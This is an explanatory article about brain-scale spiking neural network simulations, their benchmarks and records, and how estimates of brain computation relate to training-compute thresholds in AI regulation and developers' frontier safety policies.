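# Brain-scale neural simulations as evidence about compute thresholds for dangerous AI capability

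## Neurons, operations and compute thresholds

A brain-scale neural simulation is a computer program that imitates the electrical activity of a network with as many nerve cells as an animal's brain. Supercomputers have run such simulations at sizes approaching the human brain, and engineers publish their speed and energy use. Forecasters try to express what the brain does as a rate of computer arithmetic, and then to estimate how much arithmetic it would take to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system with similar abilities. Lawmakers have begun to attach duties to AI models according to the amount of arithmetic used to train them. Together, these efforts look like an argument that starts with simulated neurons and ends with the point at which AI becomes dangerous.

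### Neurons and their simulation

A neuron is a cell that signals electrically. When the voltage across its outer membrane rises past a critical level, the neuron fires a spike, a pulse of about a thousandth of a second that travels along a fibre to other neurons. The point where the fibre meets another neuron is a synapse. A spike that reaches a synapse raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage, and the size of that effect is the synaptic weight. Brains learn largely by changing these weights.

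The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and between 100 trillion and 1 quadrillion synapses (10^14 to 10^15), or roughly 1,200 to 12,000 synapses per neuron. Any estimate that assumes a fixed amount of computation per synapse carries the same tenfold uncertainty. Neuron counts are more certain but are a poor guide to ability. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that elephants have 257 billion neurons, three times the human figure.

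A spiking neural network is a simulated network whose neurons send spikes. The program stores at least one number for each neuron (its voltage) and one for each synapse (its weight). At each small time step, it updates the voltages, finds the neurons that have crossed the critical level, and delivers their spikes by adding the relevant weights to the receiving neurons. The delivery of one spike through one synapse is called a synaptic event. Large simulations mostly use point neurons, which have one voltage for the whole cell and ignore its branching shape. More detailed models split the cell into compartments or simulate the membrane channels that let charged particles through.

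The program also needs to specify which neurons connect to which. For a worm or a fruit fly, this can come from a connectome, a complete map of the connections. No mammal has been fully mapped yet. The largest volume of human tissue that researchers have imaged finely enough to see synapses is about a cubic millimetre, and researchers had fully checked the tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. So anyone who simulates a network the size of the human brain has to fill in most of the connections using statistical rules or random numbers.

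Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs by any means, and an emulation if it matches them by carrying out the same internal causal processes at a chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

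Engineers use "simulation" more loosely, for any program that runs model neurons, including when they report benchmark results. A network of 86 billion point neurons with random wiring counts as a simulation in this sense, but it does not emulate any particular person's brain, and nobody has shown that its outputs match a person's.

### Counting operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that the computer stores in a form of scientific notation. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures a rate, in operations per second. The two are easy to confuse because estimates of the brain's computing power are rates and most legal thresholds for AI are totals. Multiplying a rate by a length of time gives a total.

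The Nvidia H100, a chip that AI companies have used heavily for training, has a peak capacity close to 10^15 FLOP/s in a common number format. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so one chip running at full speed for that long would perform about 7.8 × 10^21 FLOP. Real training runs use many chips and never reach full speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, therefore multiplies the number of chips, the peak rate of each, the duration, and the share of the peak that the run achieves, typically 20 to 60 per cent for language models. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 H100s. If they ran for ninety days at 40 per cent of their peak, the total would be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is not far from the 3.8 × 10^25 that the study gives for the main phase of that model's training.

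Simulating a brain requires memory and communication as well as arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain in real time would take about 10^14 FLOP/s, which a single modern chip can manage, and one to two terabytes of memory, which is several times what any such chip holds. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) assumes that memory and communication are always adequate, and warns that a FLOP/s estimate therefore cannot show which actual computers could do the brain's work.

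Training a model means setting its parameters, the numbers that play roughly the part of synaptic weights, and inference means using the model afterwards. A standard approximation for language models is 6 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) during training, and 2 FLOP during inference. Training takes far more computation in total mainly because a large model processes trillions of tokens during it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that needs about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture and needed about 10^19, a billion times as much, to train. So a computer big enough to run an AI system with human abilities could be far too small to train one.

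(The boundary is not always clean. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues put the search for each move at about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and the training on that move at about 10^11. They would count both as training compute, which means that more than 99 per cent of this model's "training" consisted of running it.)

### What developers mean by dangerous

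The companies that build the most advanced AI models define dangerous capability by the harm a model could help cause. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' published policies and lists capability thresholds first among their shared elements. These thresholds are levels at which particular abilities would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) shows how one company sets such a level. Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the minimal set of capabilities the model would need to do so. The misuse cases involve chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation. Google also tracks a model's skill at machine-learning research, on the grounds that fast automated research could leave society less able to manage AI.

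OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 would have given. It reaches "Critical" if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which the company has revised several times since, has a threshold for AI research. The company clarified in April 2026 that this threshold means AI that doubles the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities.

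The threshold for harm is a choice that depends on its purpose. OpenAI keeps a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, and sets the threshold there at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. The same document notes that the *Preparedness Framework* does not depend on legal compute thresholds. OpenAI's own test of danger is based on what a model can do, not on training compute alone.

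Such tests are hard to run well. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the thresholds for AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

### Why regulators count compute

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, or sometimes a rate of computation, above which legal duties or limits apply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes thresholds in general as simple decision rules under which anyone who exceeds a fixed value gets more scrutiny. American regulators, for example, supervise banks more closely if they hold $250 billion or more in assets. The best-known AI thresholds are 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 FLOP in a Biden administration executive order that has since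 been rescinded.

Regulators use training compute as a proxy for capability, and ultimately for risk, largely because a developer can estimate it while still drawing up a budget. Test results are available only once there is a model to test, and effects on the public can be seen only after release. Outsiders such as data-centre operators can also check the compute figure without seeing the model. Large training runs are expensive, so a compute threshold applies mainly to companies that can afford to comply.

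Compute thresholds are useful only if compute is related to capability, and it is. Erben and colleagues cite a comparison of 231 language models in which larger training runs were associated with better prediction of the next token. The relationship is weaker for any particular skill. In one experiment they describe, a small model's score on a test of school mathematics rose from 45 to 68 per cent after extra training that used about 2 per cent of its original compute. Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies* raises a related concern about training for reasoning, which comes after the main phase and has produced large gains with little compute. If that continues at larger scales, a future model could stay well under a threshold and still be far more capable than the models the threshold was meant for.

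Hardly anyone therefore defends compute as a direct measure of danger. Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, call it an imperfect proxy for risk but argue that it is the most suitable metric for a first filter. Bommasani and colleagues are less favourable and would not use it alone. In Recital 111 of the AI Act, EU lawmakers describe cumulative training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

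### Five steps from a benchmark to a threshold

Deriving a statutory compute threshold from a brain simulation requires five steps, each of which adds its own assumption.

1. *Benchmark result.* Engineers run a spiking network of known size and record its speed and energy use. The assumption is that the network does enough of what living tissue does for its cost to be informative about a brain.
2. *Brain FLOP/s.* Forecasters scale a cost per neuron or per synaptic event up to the whole human brain. They assume that the operations they count are the ones that produce the brain's abilities, with little of importance left out and little waste left in.
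3. *Training FLOP.* They turn the rate into a total, for example by multiplying it by the seconds a person spends growing up. This assumes that the cost of training an AI system bears some known relation to the cost of running a brain.
4. *Capability.* They expect a model with that much training to have roughly human abilities, dangerous ones included. The assumption here is that compute largely determines capability, whatever the data and the training method.
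5. *Threshold.* A legislature writes the total, or some fraction of it, into law. It assumes that a fixed number will separate dangerous models from harmless ones, and will go on doing so as training methods improve.

People seldom assert the whole chain at once. Hardware engineers supply the first step and mostly have no view on the last. Carlsmith worked on the second, as an input to a colleague's study of the third, and thought any figure from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s could plausibly be enough to match the brain. That range spans a factor of ten thousand, so the uncertainty in this one step is much larger than the differences regulators argue about, such as the tenfold difference between the European and American thresholds.

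Carlsmith asks how much computation would be *enough* to do what the brain does, and points out that this is easier to show than the minimum required, since there may be more efficient ways to do the same tasks. A regulator who hopes to catch every dangerous model needs to know the least compute that could produce one, and that could be far lower than even a perfect estimate of what is enough.

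## How a spiking-network simulation runs and how its speed is measured

The first of those steps depends on measuring how long a computer takes to simulate one second of activity in a network of model neurons, and how much energy it uses. Engineers often make these measurements on a network that Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published in 2014. It has 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses, and represents the tissue under 1 square millimetre of the surface of the cortex, the outer sheet of the mammalian brain. The neurons lie in four layers, each with an excitatory population, whose spikes raise the voltage of the neurons they reach, and an inhibitory population, whose spikes lower it. The program draws the individual connections at random, using a probability for each pair of populations that comes from experimental data.

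Van Albada, Rowley and colleagues (2018) explain in *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker and the Neural Network...* that this is the smallest network in which the number of synapses per neuron and the chance that two neurons connect are both realistic. Neurons in a larger piece of cortex have only moderately more synapses each, so from this size on, the memory needed for a simulation grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons. The model, known as the cortical microcircuit benchmark, is now the standard test of simulation speed.

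### The neuron equation

Every neuron in the benchmark is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a point neuron that adds up its input while its voltage leaks back towards a resting level. Two equations describe neuron i between its spikes:

τ_m dV_i/dt = −(V_i − E_L) + R_m I_i

τ_s dI_i/dt = −I_i + τ_s Σ_j J_ij s_j(t − d_j)

In the first equation, the voltage decays towards rest while incoming current pushes it away. In the second, the current also decays, and it jumps whenever a spike arrives from another neuron j. Van Albada and colleagues give the values for the benchmark.

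| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| V_i | Voltage across the membrane of neuron i | Changes with time t |
| I_i | Total synaptic current into neuron i | Changes with time t |
| E_L | Resting voltage | −65 millivolts (mV) |
| R_m | Membrane resistance, which converts current to voltage | 40 megaohms |
| τ_m | Time constant for the decay of the voltage | 10 milliseconds (ms) |
| τ_s | Time constant for the decay of the current | 0.5 ms |
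| J_ij | Synaptic weight: the jump in current from one spike of neuron j | About 88 picoamperes for most excitatory synapses, four times that and negative for inhibitory ones |
| s_j | The spikes of neuron j, as a series of instantaneous pulses | Changes with time t |
| d_j | Delay before a spike of neuron j takes effect | 1.5 ms on average for excitatory neurons, 0.75 ms for inhibitory ones |

When the voltage reaches −50 mV, the neuron fires. The program then resets the voltage to −65 mV and holds it there for 2 ms. With these values, one excitatory spike raises the receiving neuron's voltage by at most about 0.15 mV, so a resting neuron would need about a hundred such spikes at once to fire.

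Both equations have an exact solution, so a program that advances in fixed steps of 0.1 ms can compute each new voltage and current from the old ones using precomputed constants. This update takes about six FLOP. NEST, the open-source simulator behind many of the benchmark results, works this way.

### One cycle, and the path of one spike

A simulator spreads the neurons over many processor cores, the units of a chip that each run their own instructions. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, ran the benchmark on four machine-learning chips from the company Graphcore. These have 5,888 cores between them, or one for every 13 neurons, and each core has its own small memory. The program repeats four phases:

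1. *Update.* Each core advances its own neurons by one step and notes which of them fired. A neuron in the benchmark fires about 3.2 times a second, so only about 25 of the 77,169 fire in any one step.
2. *Collocate.* The program gathers the identification numbers of those neurons into compact lists.
3. *Communicate.* The cores exchange the lists.
4. *Deliver.* Each core looks up the synapses that it stores for the neurons on its list, and passes their weights on to the receiving neurons.

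An excitatory neuron has about 3,900 outgoing synapses. When it fires, in the fastest arrangement that Schöfmann and colleagues found, the simulation sends its ID number to 368 cores, each of which holds ten or eleven of those synapses. For each synapse, the core reads seven bytes: two identify the receiving neuron, one gives the delay and four give the weight. A real spike takes time to travel, so the core adds the weight to a ring buffer, a circular table with one slot for each of the next 60 steps. If the delay is 1.5 ms, the weight goes into the slot 15 steps ahead, and the receiving neuron's current jumps when the simulation reaches that slot. Delivering the spike to all the synapses takes about 3,900 additions and requires the cores to read about 27 kilobytes.

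The cores can work independently for as long as the shortest delay in the network, since no spike can affect another neuron sooner than that. In the benchmark the shortest delay is a single step, so the cores must exchange spikes 10,000 times for every second of biological time. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021) reports that delays in the brain range from a fraction of a millisecond between neighbours to several milliseconds between regions. A whole-brain model contains both short and long delays. The short local delays determine how often all the processors must communicate, unless the program assigns neurons to processors in a way that follows the brain's layout, according to a companion paper of the same title.

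### Why arithmetic is seldom the limit

It is easy to count the arithmetic roughly. Updating 77,169 neurons 10,000 times at six FLOP each comes to about 4.6 × 10^9 FLOP per second of biological time. Delivery adds about one FLOP per synaptic event, and there are nearly 10^9 of those. The total is under 6 × 10^9. If arithmetic were the limit, one H100 chip, with its peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s, could run the benchmark more than 100,000 times faster than real time. The fastest digital machines manage a little over twenty. (Simulators use more precise number formats than the one behind that peak, but this explains only a small part of the gap.)

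The operation count is also a poor guide to which phase takes longest. Updates need almost five times as many FLOP as delivery, yet Schöfmann and colleagues found that updates took the least time of the four phases and delivery the most.

Spike delivery is slow on ordinary processors partly because of how they access memory. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small, fast store, and fetches data it is likely to need next. Which synapses it needs depends on which neurons fired, so the program jumps between what *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* describes as essentially random places in memory. The cache therefore helps little, and the processor has to wait for data. The Graphcore chips avoid this delay by storing all the synapses right beside the cores. Delivery is still their slowest phase, partly because they have to add the weights one at a time,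 whereas they can update neurons in pairs.

The small size of the messages between processors is a second source of delay. *OACM* (2026), a paper on a new communication method, describes large numbers of tiny network packets and processors that sit idle waiting for one another. *CerebroSim* (2026), a simulator for the LineShine supercomputer, combines many spikes into each message and uses the model's synaptic delays as time to send messages while the calculation continues.

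This slack runs out at high speed. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025), a review of results on the benchmark, considers a target of 100 times real time, which would leave 1 microsecond to compute each step of 0.1 ms. A message takes about 5 microseconds to cross an older version of InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers, and about 0.5 on a modern one. Even on the modern version, one message would take up half the time available for a step. A network that fits on one graphics processor (GPU) avoids these messages but has another fixed delay, because starting a piece of work on a GPU takes at least 2.5 microseconds. GeNN, a GPU simulator, does this four times per step, which limits it to about ten times real time however simple the neurons are.

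Finally, the cores have to wait for the slowest one. On the Graphcore chips, each thread (one of six streams of instructions that a core runs in turn) handles an average of 2.7 synaptic events per step. Schöfmann and colleagues estimate that the busiest thread handles 5 to 14 times that number, depending on how they arrange the synapses. A chip with a higher peak FLOP/s would shorten these delays very little.

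### Learning and branching neurons

The benchmark keeps its synaptic weights fixed, so it runs faster than it would if the network learned. In the most common model of learning, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the interval between the spikes of the two neurons it joins. The program must record recent spikes, calculate an exponential function of the interval and write the new weight to memory. *Limits to high-speed simulations of spiking neural networks using general-purpose computers* (Zenke and Gerstner, 2014) measured the extra time this takes on one core, for a network of 10,000 neurons. Plasticity made the run about 2.5 times longer in Auryn, the authors' own simulator, and 3.5 times longer in NEST. *Continuous benchmarking* (Vogelsang, Lober and colleagues, 2026) replaced the exponential in NEST with a table of precomputed values. This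 made delivery only about 5 per cent faster, so arithmetic seems to account for little of this extra time too.

Learning also calls for much longer runs. In *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021) give as one reason to simulate faster than real time that learning and development take hours or days of biological time. Simulating one day takes 72 minutes at twenty times real-time speed and ten days at a tenth of real-time speed.

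Arithmetic is a larger share of the work when neurons have many compartments, because each compartment has its own voltage and equations, which the program must solve at every step. If each neuron in the benchmark had a thousand compartments, and each compartment took as much computation as a whole point neuron, updates would need about 5 × 10^12 FLOP per second of biological time. The number of spikes to deliver between neurons need not change. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) likewise contrast software for branching neurons, which has to evaluate large numbers of equations in parallel, with simulations of large networks of point neurons, where the main bottleneck is communication. FLOP/s is therefore a reasonable measure of the difficulty of a very detailed simulation, but a bad one for the simple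 networks that hold the size and speed records.

### The real-time factor and the energy per synaptic event

The real-time factor is the computing time divided by the biological time that the run covers:

q_RTF = T_wall / T_model

T_wall is the real time a simulation takes to run, and T_model is the time that passes in the model. A run that takes 200 seconds to simulate 10 seconds has a real-time factor (T_wall/T_model) of 20. Engineers often quote the reciprocal when a simulation is fast, so "twenty times faster than real time" means a factor of 0.05.

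The energy per synaptic event is the energy that the computer uses during the run, divided by the number of synaptic events that it delivers:

E_syn = ∫ P(t) dt / (T_model × Σ_α N_α K_α ν_α)

The integral adds up the electrical power P from the start of the run to T_wall, and the sum covers the eight populations α. N_α is the number of neurons in population α, K_α is their average number of outgoing synapses, and ν_α is their average firing rate in spikes per second.

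In 10 seconds of biological time, the microcircuit produces about 2.47 million spikes, or 32 per neuron. Each spike reaches roughly 3,900 synapses, so there are about 9.6 billion synaptic events. Van Albada and colleagues ran these 10 seconds on SpiNNaker, a machine that the University of Manchester built from many low-power cores. The run took 200 seconds at about 277 watts, so it used 55,400 joules, or 5.8 microjoules per event (they report 5.9). Halving the run time at the same power would also have halved the energy per event.

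This figure includes the energy used to update silent neurons and to keep the machine on while cores wait, as well as the energy used to deliver spikes through synapses. A network whose neurons fire more often could therefore have a lower figure on the same hardware, because the additional energy would be spread over more events. *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware* lists earlier measurements for SpiNNaker of 20 and 110 nanojoules, at least fifty times lower than the microcircuit result. Anyone who multiplies such a figure by the number of synaptic events in a brain has to assume that the energy would be divided among events in the same way.

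### Strong and weak scaling

Engineers test strong scaling by running the same network on more and more processors to see how fast it can go. They test weak scaling by enlarging the network in proportion to the number of processors and checking whether the run time stays the same.

Strong scaling gives out early. Van Albada and colleagues ran the microcircuit in NEST on up to 32 computers, and the run time stopped improving at around three times slower than real time. When Schöfmann and colleagues went from four Graphcore chips to eight, the simulation became almost a third slower. Zenke and Gerstner describe the problem with a simple formula for the run time on n processors:

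T = α/n + β⌈log₂ n⌉ + γ(n − 1)/n

The constant α stands for work that the processors can share, so the first term shrinks as n grows. The second term, the latency of the messages, grows because more processors need more rounds of messages (the brackets mean rounding up). The third term, the time taken to move the data, approaches a constant. The run cannot take less time than the communication does, however many processors are added. Zenke and Gerstner concluded in 2014 that ordinary computers would struggle to exceed ten times real-time speed, even for networks of a few thousand neurons. On the much larger microcircuit, only machines with specialised chips have exceeded that speed.

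Weak scaling works far better. Golosio and colleagues gave each GPU about 225,000 neurons and 2.5 billion synapses, and simulated networks on up to 1,024 GPUs, for a total of 230 million neurons. Such a test mainly shows that the memory and wiring can be spread over a large machine. The same is true of a simulation with as many neurons as a brain, which may still run many times slower than the brain.

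### How engineers check accuracy

Van Albada and colleagues warn that "a highly inaccurate solution can be obtained arbitrarily fast," so a speed measurement needs to be accompanied by a check on accuracy. They compare three statistics for each population: how often the neurons fire, how irregular the intervals between their spikes are, and how strongly pairs of neurons are correlated. They cannot compare simulations spike by spike because tiny rounding differences grow until even two correct simulations produce different spikes. The reference is a NEST run that does not round spike times to the nearest time step. SpiNNaker and NEST in its normal mode each differed from the reference about as much as two reference runs with different random numbers differed from each other. Senk and colleagues recommend simulating 15 minutes of biological time for this check, though 10 seconds is enough for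 measuring speed.

Lower precision can make a simulation much faster. In one of Zenke and Gerstner's tests, on a network of 4,000 neurons, NEST ran more than ten times faster after they replaced its usual method of solving the equations with the simplest one. Two other simulators that use the simple method matched NEST's firing rates, but one differed measurably in how irregular its spikes were.

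Shortcuts also make the check easier to pass. Senk and colleagues cite a study in which replacing the varied weights in each population with their average left the correlations unchanged. A program can also regenerate the connections from random numbers each time it needs them instead of storing them. Both shortcuts greatly reduce memory use, but neither works for a network whose individual synapses have to learn. Senk and colleagues accept such results if engineers declare the shortcut. They also note that a theory of average population activity, which has no individual neurons, reproduces some of the main statistics. The benchmark also includes no task, so matching it cannot show that a network needed the computation a simulator used to run it.

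### What makes results hard to compare

Energy figures depend on where engineers measure the power. Van Albada and colleagues got 4.4 microjoules per event for NEST when they counted only the computers, and 5.8 when they included the network switch that connects them. Including the switch also raised the most efficient number of computers from two to three. Senk and colleagues recommend measuring at the power outlet and including everything the run needs except room cooling. Schöfmann and colleagues used readings from the chips, which leave out the host computer. They warn that their 3.6-fold advantage over an earlier system partly reflects differences in what each team measured.

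Real cortex receives spikes from the rest of the brain, which the benchmark replaces with either random spikes or a constant current with the same average effect. The constant current produces much the same activity and takes less computation, because the program does not have to generate random numbers. Random input spikes also raise the measured energy per event, because they use energy but the formula counts only events caused by spikes from the network's own neurons.

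Neither measure includes the time needed to build the network. Schöfmann and colleagues needed more than two minutes to prepare the microcircuit, after which their chips could simulate 10 seconds of biological time in less than half a second. On SpiNNaker, generating the connections took about an hour, down from more than eight, for a run of 200 seconds. Build time hardly matters to someone who simulates days of learning, but it could be most of the total time for a series of short experiments on different networks. Senk and colleagues left build time out because they considered the software too immature for a meaningful comparison.

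The software also keeps changing. On the same supercomputer, Vogelsang and colleagues found that version 3.8 of NEST needed 60 per cent less time for the microcircuit than version 3.5. The network was identical, so the model did not require most of the time that version 3.5 took. Even a fixed set-up can be hard to repeat. During the pandemic, researchers at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, where much of the work on NEST takes place, got significantly different results from what they believed were identical specifications. In some cases they needed months to find the small discrepancy responsible.

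## The record of simulations at the scale of animal and human brains

The mathematician Eugene Izhikevich finished the first simulation with as many neurons as a human brain in October 2005. The network had 100 billion point neurons and almost 10^15 synapses, laid out like the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex. A cluster of 27 processors took 50 days to simulate one second, about 4.3 million times slower than real time. At ten bytes per synapse, the connections would have filled 10,000 terabytes, so the program regenerated them at every step instead of storing them. Izhikevich ran the simulation to learn what one of that size would require. He described it on a personal website, where he wrote that one simulated second could make no significant contribution to neuroscience.

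Later teams had far larger computers. Some used the extra capacity to store every synapse, some to run their simulations faster, and one to model each cell in much more detail.

### IBM's "cat-scale" network and Markram's objection

IBM's Almaden laboratory in California simulated the brains of smaller animals before larger ones. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) lists its early results in a survey of large simulations. A "mouse-scale" cortex of 8 million neurons ran ten times slower than real time, and a "rat-scale" cortex of 58 million ran 65 times slower. Both had completely random wiring.

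In 2009 the laboratory announced a network of 1.6 billion point neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses, with wiring based on the anatomy of the cat. It ran on a Blue Gene/P supercomputer with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory, or about 16 bytes per synapse. The program stored each synapse individually and allowed its strength to change through learning. IBM reported that the simulation ran 643 times slower than real time for each spike per second of average firing rate. At the 19.1 spikes per second that Lu and colleagues list, it would run about 12,000 times slower than real time.

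IBM said that the network exceeded the scale of a cat's cortex, and news reports described it as a simulated cat brain. That November, Henry Markram called the claim a hoax in an open letter to IBM's chief technology officer. Markram led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which had been using an IBM supercomputer since 2005 to simulate one small column of rat cortex down to the ion channels in its cell membranes. He argued that the IBM model's neurons had no branches or detailed ion channels, and that its synapses were trivially simple. He wrote that the model did not come close to the complexity of an ant's brain, let alone a cat's, and that it was not much of a technical feat, because anyone with a big enough computer could make a billion points interact.

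IBM's statement about scale was correct, since a cat's cortex has fewer neurons and synapses than the network did. Markram's complaint was about the word "cat", and on that he had the better case: nobody had shown that the network did anything a cat does. But the same test counts against his own approach. A model with every branch and channel in place might also fail to behave like the animal, and in 2009 nobody had checked that either. (Markram was not a neutral party, as Blue Brain's case for funding rested on the importance of detail.)

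### A hundred trillion synapses on Sequoia

IBM's next large runs simulated TrueNorth, a neuromorphic chip the laboratory was designing. It wrote a program called Compass to test the design on supercomputers before the chip existed. Lu and colleagues list a run from 2012 with 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses, which took 388 seconds for each second of biological time. Later that year IBM used the whole of Sequoia, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with almost 1.6 million processor cores, to simulate 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses, which took 1,542 seconds for each second of biological time.

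The chip's design explains how so many synapses fitted in Sequoia's memory. Each TrueNorth core is a grid in which 256 input lines cross 256 neurons. Each of the 65,536 crossings is a synapse that is either on or off, with no other strength of its own. Multiplying the crossings per core by the 2.084 billion cores that Sequoia simulated gives 1.37 × 10^14, so the synapse count includes every crossing, whether or not the network used it. At one bit each, the synapses would take up about 17 terabytes, a little over 1 per cent of Sequoia's memory.

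The simulation had as many neurons as six human brains, but each neuron had at most 256 synapses, compared with an average of at least 1,200 in a real brain. IBM's researchers said they had not built a biologically realistic simulation of the human brain.

### Cortex and cerebellum on the K computer

In 2013 a Japanese and German team ran the NEST simulator on 82,944 nodes (linked computers) of the K supercomputer in Kobe. The published version of the run had 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses, and took about 41 minutes (2,482 seconds) to simulate one second. The Sequoia run had about 285 times as many neurons, but in the K run each neuron had about 6,000 synapses, which is realistic for cortex, and many of the synapses could change through learning. K had 16 gigabytes of memory per node, which allowed up to 120 bytes per synapse, almost a thousand times what a TrueNorth switch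 uses.

Another team later fitted 6 billion neurons and 24.5 trillion synapses on 63,504 nodes of the same machine. Simulating one second of activity took 322 seconds, nearly eight times faster than NEST, for a network more than twice as large. In this model the chance of a connection depended on the distance between two neurons, whereas any neuron in NEST's test network could connect to any other. Spikes that mostly stay local are easier to route, which probably explains some of the difference in speed.

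K also ran the first human-scale model of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The cerebellum holds about 80 per cent of the brain's neurons in a regular, layered sheet. The model, published in 2020, had 68 billion neurons. The team tested it on a reflex in which the eyes follow a moving scene, and saw activity similar to recordings from animals. Lu and colleagues put the model's real-time factor at 416, while the team's own paper gives 578.

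This network had over thirty times as many neurons as the NEST network and ran several times faster on the same number of nodes. By Lu and colleagues' figure, neurons in the cerebellum have only about 85 synapses each, so 68 billion of them would have roughly 6 trillion synapses, about half as many as NEST stored. A simulation can therefore include most of the neurons in a human brain but at most about 6 per cent of its synapses.

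### Fudan's 86 billion neurons

Lu and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, built the first human-scale whole-brain model with a structure taken from brain scans. Their Digital Brain has 86 billion point neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. They used scans of grey matter to set the number of neurons in each voxel, a cube of tissue 3 millimetres across, and scans of the fibres between regions to set the chance of a connection between voxels. Simulating one second of brain activity on 14,012 GPUs took 65 seconds when the neurons fired 7 times a second on average, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times a second.

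Part of this speed comes from coarser time steps. The Fudan program advances 1 ms at a time, while NEST uses 0.1 ms, so the Fudan program needs a tenth as many updates and exchanges of spikes. Part of the speed also comes from having fewer synapses, about half the lowest estimate for a human brain and a twentieth of the highest.

Even that total is hard to reconstruct. Lu and colleagues give each neuron in the cortex 1,000 incoming connections and each neuron in the cerebellum 100. The cerebellum has 69 billion neurons and the cortex has most of the other 17 billion, which gives about 24 trillion connections, half the published figure. The published figure may count each connection twice, because the model has a fast and a slow type of synapse for both excitation and inhibition.

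It is also unclear whether the program stored its synapses. Golosio and colleagues write that the Digital Brain does not store information for individual synapses, but Lu and colleagues describe tables that hold the sender, type and weight of each one. The GPUs had a total of 224 terabytes of memory, which is less than five bytes for each of 47.8 trillion synapses. The program for the Graphcore chips needed seven bytes per synapse. If there were really 24 trillion connections, there would be more than nine bytes for each, and the tables could fit.

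The Fudan team also tried to make the model behave like a particular person's brain. They adjusted the synaptic strengths in a smaller version, with 200 million neurons, until its activity matched that person's functional MRI scans, which track blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. They then drew the strengths for the full-size model from the same statistical distributions. In a task where the person judged images, the model's signals correlated with the real ones at more than 0.65. Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, call this the first run of its size to combine measured biological constraints with a cognitive task, but add that such experiments show the brain only "in broad strokes". One voxel of cortex in the model contains about 800,000 neurons, and many different patterns of spikes among them would give the same average signal. The team had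 also tuned the model to scan data, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

### A mouse cortex with branching neurons

In November 2025, Kuriyama and colleagues, a team from Japan and the United States, presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, the successor to the K computer. The model has 9 million neurons, a ten-thousandth as many as the Fudan model, and 26 billion synapses. But it represents each neuron as a branching tree with hundreds of compartments, team member Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire. Simulating one second of activity took at most 32 seconds.

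The team wrote a simulator called Neulite for the purpose and, according to its *Publication* page, used a perisomatic model. In such a model, the membrane around the cell body has detailed ion channels, while the branches conduct signals passively. Real branches also have active channels, so even these neurons are simplified.

This level of detail took far more hardware per neuron. According to *CerebroSim*, the run used 145,728 nodes, so each node handled about 62 neurons, compared with about 6 million per GPU in the Fudan simulation.

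### Golosio's run and the JUPITER projection

The main achievement of Golosio and colleagues, in December 2025, was a way to build very large networks directly in the memory of many GPUs. They tested it on Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer, where their largest run simulated 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion individually stored synapses on 1,024 GPUs. Each neuron received 11,250 connections from randomly chosen neurons and fired about eight times a second. After letting the activity settle for half a second, the team simulated one second in steps of 0.1 ms. The synapses had fixed weights, whereas in the older NEST benchmark on which the network is modelled, the weights between excitatory neurons can change through learning.

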